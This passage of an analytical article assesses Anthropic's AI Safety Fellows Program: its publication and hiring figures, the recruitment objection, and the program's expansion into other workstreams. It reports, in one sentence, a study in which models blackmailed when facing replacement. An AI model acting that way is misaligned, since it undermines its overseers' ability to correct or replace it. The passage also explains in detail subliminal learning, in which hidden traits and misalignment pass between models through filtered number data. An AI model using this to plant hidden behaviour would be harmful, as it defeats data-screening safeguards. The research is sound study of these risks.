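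| Job posting for May and July 2026 | Over 80% produced papers in "previous cohorts" | Over 40% received an offer |
| Job posting for July 2026 | Over 80% produced papers in "one of our earlier cohorts" | 25–50% received an offer |
| Program page for January 2027 | Over 65% of more than 200 fellows published work | Over 35% of past cohorts joined |

The 80% figure probably describes only the first cohort, as Anthropic wrote on its program page. If that cohort had the planned 10 to 15 members, at most two of them finished without a paper. This is a very good result for people who were supposed to be new to the field, but it falls short of the target of a first-author paper for every fellow. Some fellows produced no paper, and the 80% could include fellows who ran a few experiments and were listed as fifth author.

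Anthropic soon relaxed the target. In its posting for October 2025, it described the goal as a public output such as "a paper submission" and did not mention authorship. A paper could meet that goal without being accepted for publication.

The drop from 80% to 65% may reflect publication delays rather than worse results from later fellows. A fellow can produce a paper months before publishing it, and those who started in July 2026 were still partway through their four months when Anthropic was recruiting for January 2027. If 40 of the 200 fellows had started too recently to publish, the 130 who had published would make up 81% of the remaining 160. Without the size of each cohort, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether this explains the drop or whether quality fell as the program grew. The newer figure is also broader in one respect, because it counts published "work", and Anthropic's examples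 include Petri, a software tool for testing how models behave.

Neither percentage measures what the program added. Anthropic chose people who had passed several rounds of tests, and some of them would have written safety papers anyway, at a university or in another fellowship. Anthropic could estimate the program's effect better by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place over the next two years. *Where do AI Safety fellows go*, a LessWrong analysis of more than 600 people who had been through safety fellowships, has the same limitation. Its author lists the counterfactual effect of fellowships as a question for future work and says they have no method for answering it.

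### Subliminal Learning

*Subliminal Learning*, a paper from the first cohort, came out in July 2025, about four months after the first fellows were due to start. Anthropic credits it to the fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le and their coauthors, with mentors including Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI. Several outside groups have since repeated the work.

Cloud, Le and their coauthors tested whether a model can pick up a trait from text written by another model, even after every example that shows the trait has been removed. Companies often train new models partly on such text, and removing those examples is the obvious precaution if the older model has a bad trait.

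They started with two copies of the same language model. They gave one copy, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the list begins 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, and an owl-loving teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The researchers kept only answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the requested format. The second copy, the student, trained only on these lists and never saw the instruction about owls. The training made it more likely to continue the lists as the teacher had. When the researchers then asked about its favorite animal, the student showed the teacher's preference for owls.

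In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with wolves on Qwen, a model anyone can download. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about animals before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves.

The lists did not seem to contain a disguised reference to the animal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the original researchers asked other language models to find the trait in the data, and the models failed. Shuffling the numbers within each answer also destroyed the effect, even though a human reader would see no difference between the two versions.

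The most informative check used a student built on a different model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls* that numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher did not pass the love of owls to a Qwen student. The signal seems to depend on internal details that two copies of the same model share, rather than on a code for "owl" that any capable model might have learned.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the original paper's mathematical argument for this. Under certain conditions, a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher and learns to imitate the teacher's output also moves towards the teacher in other respects. Learning to imitate an owl-loving teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards loving owls.

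Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They recorded the model's internal activity with and without the instruction to love an animal. The average difference between the two is a steering vector, which changes the model's behavior when added to its internal activity. Training on the numbers gave the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared.

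Anthropic reports that the effect that passes on a love of owls also transmits misalignment, meaning aims or behavior that the developers did not intend. In a later study with Evans, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. A company searching the training data for French or names would not have detected this, because the data contained neither.

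### How the result has held up

Outside researchers have since disagreed about how robust the effect is. Much of the argument concerns LoRA, a method of retraining a model that takes relatively little compute. LoRA leaves each of the model's weight matrices, W, unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices, BA. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and limits how many independent directions the change can take.

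Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt the student had during training. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with Qwen's default system prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile product of the training method.

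Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, varies with the rank, and when they tuned it for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest. With about 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student. But full retraining could also transmit the preference with far more data. Tang and colleagues also got the effect by fully retraining a small model. Calling the effect an artifact therefore seems too strong, though the training method clearly matters a great deal.

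The requirement for a shared base model has also turned out to be less strict. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small models and counted the students that favored the target animal more than any comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their original training data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points. So transfer between different models is possible but usually tiny. Anthropic still says on its program page that the effect occurs only with a shared base.

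### Budget and public models

According to Nief and colleagues, the fellows retrained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's paid API and also used an open Qwen model. These models fit the pilot's rule that fellows should work with publicly available models, and the results did not depend on access to Claude.

Teams at the University of Chicago, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford found weak points in the experiment by running it on Qwen, the open model. They could not examine the OpenAI results in the same way because OpenAI does not disclose how its API retrains a model. Nief and colleagues gave this as their reason for concentrating on open models.

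The basic experiment is also cheap. Blank and colleagues used 10,000 lists for each student. At roughly 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per list, and with ten passes through the data, training takes 10 million tokens. One high-end chip could probably do that in under an hour for a model the size of Qwen's, for a few dollars. Through an API, at an assumed $25 per million tokens, it would cost $250. Repetition is the main expense, since the researchers needed different animals, models and comparison groups. A hundred API runs would cost $25,000, or about five weeks of two fellows' average share of the research budget, which is easily within the pilot's means.

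### Other work by fellows

Anthropic credits the first cohort with several other projects. In one, on "agentic misalignment", fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where the models could send emails. Models from several developers engaged in harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. In another project, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released free software for tracing some of the internal steps behind a model's answer.

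In a later project, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian used AI agents to find flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The agents found weaknesses that would have let an attacker take $4.6 million, and two previously unknown flaws. Rumage attributes this work to the first cohort, probably mistakenly. Anthropic does not list it among the first cohort's papers, although it describes the project further down the same page.

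Anthropic's dates are not entirely clear either. It lists a method for quickly blocking new kinds of jailbreak among the first cohort's papers, but places that work a year before the smart-contract project. Anthropic was already advertising the smart-contract results to applicants whose deadline was 12 January 2026, and a full year before then the first cohort had not started. Either "a year" is approximate or the jailbreak work began as one of the informal collaborations that preceded the program.

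### Jobs at Anthropic and elsewhere

Over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time, which would be at least five to seven people if the cohort was its planned size. The later figure of over 35% covers a much larger group. If nearly all of the 200 fellows belonged to "past cohorts", at least 70 joined, several times the number Anthropic had planned to admit to the whole pilot.

These figures count people who took jobs, whereas the figures in Anthropic's job postings count offers. A fellow who turned down an Anthropic offer and joined a university would appear only in Anthropic's count. The 25–50% range that Anthropic gave in spring 2026 suggests that offer rates varied a lot between cohorts, and that at least one cohort had a far lower rate than the first.

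Anthropic also says it has helped "many more fellows" to work on safety full-time at other organizations, but doesn't say how many or name the employers. Some of the remaining fellows presumably returned to their studies or old careers, which would be a loss for a program meant to bring people into the field.

### The objection about recruitment

Anthropic justified the program by citing the need for a broader pool of safety researchers, but it also uses the program to recruit. Its models are among those that most need outside scrutiny, and researchers who join its staff can no longer provide it. Fellows who hope for a job also have a reason to choose projects that please their mentors, and perhaps to avoid ones that would embarrass the company.

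Anthropic has been fairly open about this use of the program. In its British posting for the October 2025 cohort, it wrote that outside collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". By then, it had also begun asking for interest in a full-time role at the company. Applications for that cohort closed on 17 August 2025, about a month before the first six-month fellowships were due to end, so Anthropic made this change before it had seen the pilot's final results.

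The best reply to the objection is that fellows publish their work, so people who never join Anthropic can use and correct it, as the research on subliminal learning shows. But this applies only to what a fellow produces during the program. A researcher who then spends ten years at Anthropic may publish much less.

Another reply is that many fellows go elsewhere. Anthropic made the program's lead responsible for helping to place successful fellows both at Anthropic and at other safety organizations. Figures would make this reply more convincing. If, for example, 30% of fellows had taken safety jobs at universities, nonprofits or government institutes, the program would have done a lot for the wider field while also supplying Anthropic with staff.

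Anthropic also points out that it doesn't guarantee anyone a job. That is fair to applicants, who know the risk, but it does little to answer the objection, because fellows competing for uncertain offers have more reason to please their mentors than fellows whose jobs are already settled.

Anthropic reduces outside scrutiny most when it hires people who would otherwise have done safety research at a university. It has not said how many of its hires would have done so.

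Published debate about the program and detailed accounts by people who completed it are hard to find. Outside writers have mostly discussed safety fellowships in general. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that almost all entry programs train researchers, although few people think research is the field's most neglected career. This criticism applies to the Fellows Program, though the opening of the post does not single it out. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, from December 2026, compares the projects offered by MATS and three other fellowships but does not include Anthropic's. Most of the evidence on the program's results therefore comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in making it look successful.

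### From safety research to AI research

Anthropic first widened the program to include security, advertising a separate track for AI security fellows in the May and July 2026 cohorts. The track had five potential mentors of its own, including Nicholas Carlini. Anthropic argued that models had become good enough at hacking to be useful in practice, and it wanted help using them for defense. This was still close to the program's original purpose, which Anthropic now described as accelerating "AI security and safety research".

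The next change went further. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that, because the safety program had succeeded, it was expanding it "across teams at Anthropic". It dropped the aim of accelerating safety research from its general description, leaving only the aim of fostering talent. There were now five workstreams:

- AI safety
- AI security
- machine learning systems and performance, which concerns the software and hardware that models run on
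- reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results
- economics and societal impacts, which USC Viterbi listed in September as the Anthropic Institute Fellows, with a focus on economics and policy

Machine learning systems and reinforcement learning are central to building better models. Researchers can use either for safety, for example by studying how a badly chosen reward leads a model to cheat, but a faster training system helps Anthropic train any model.

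Anthropic changed its criteria for applicants at the same time. In the earlier posting, for May 2026, it wanted people who were motivated by "reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" and keen to move into safety research. In the spring posting, it asked all applicants to care about making AI safe and beneficial and to want to move into "empirical AI research", and it kept the line about catastrophic risks only for the safety workstream.

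This supports the objection about recruitment more strongly than the hiring figures do. Hiring former fellows for the safety team at least adds to the work Anthropic set out to expand, but the newer workstreams also train people for the rest of its business. These workstreams did not replace the original safety workstream, which has continued with the same five research areas as in 2024. Anthropic has not published the number of fellows in each workstream, so it is unclear how many of the 200 worked on safety.
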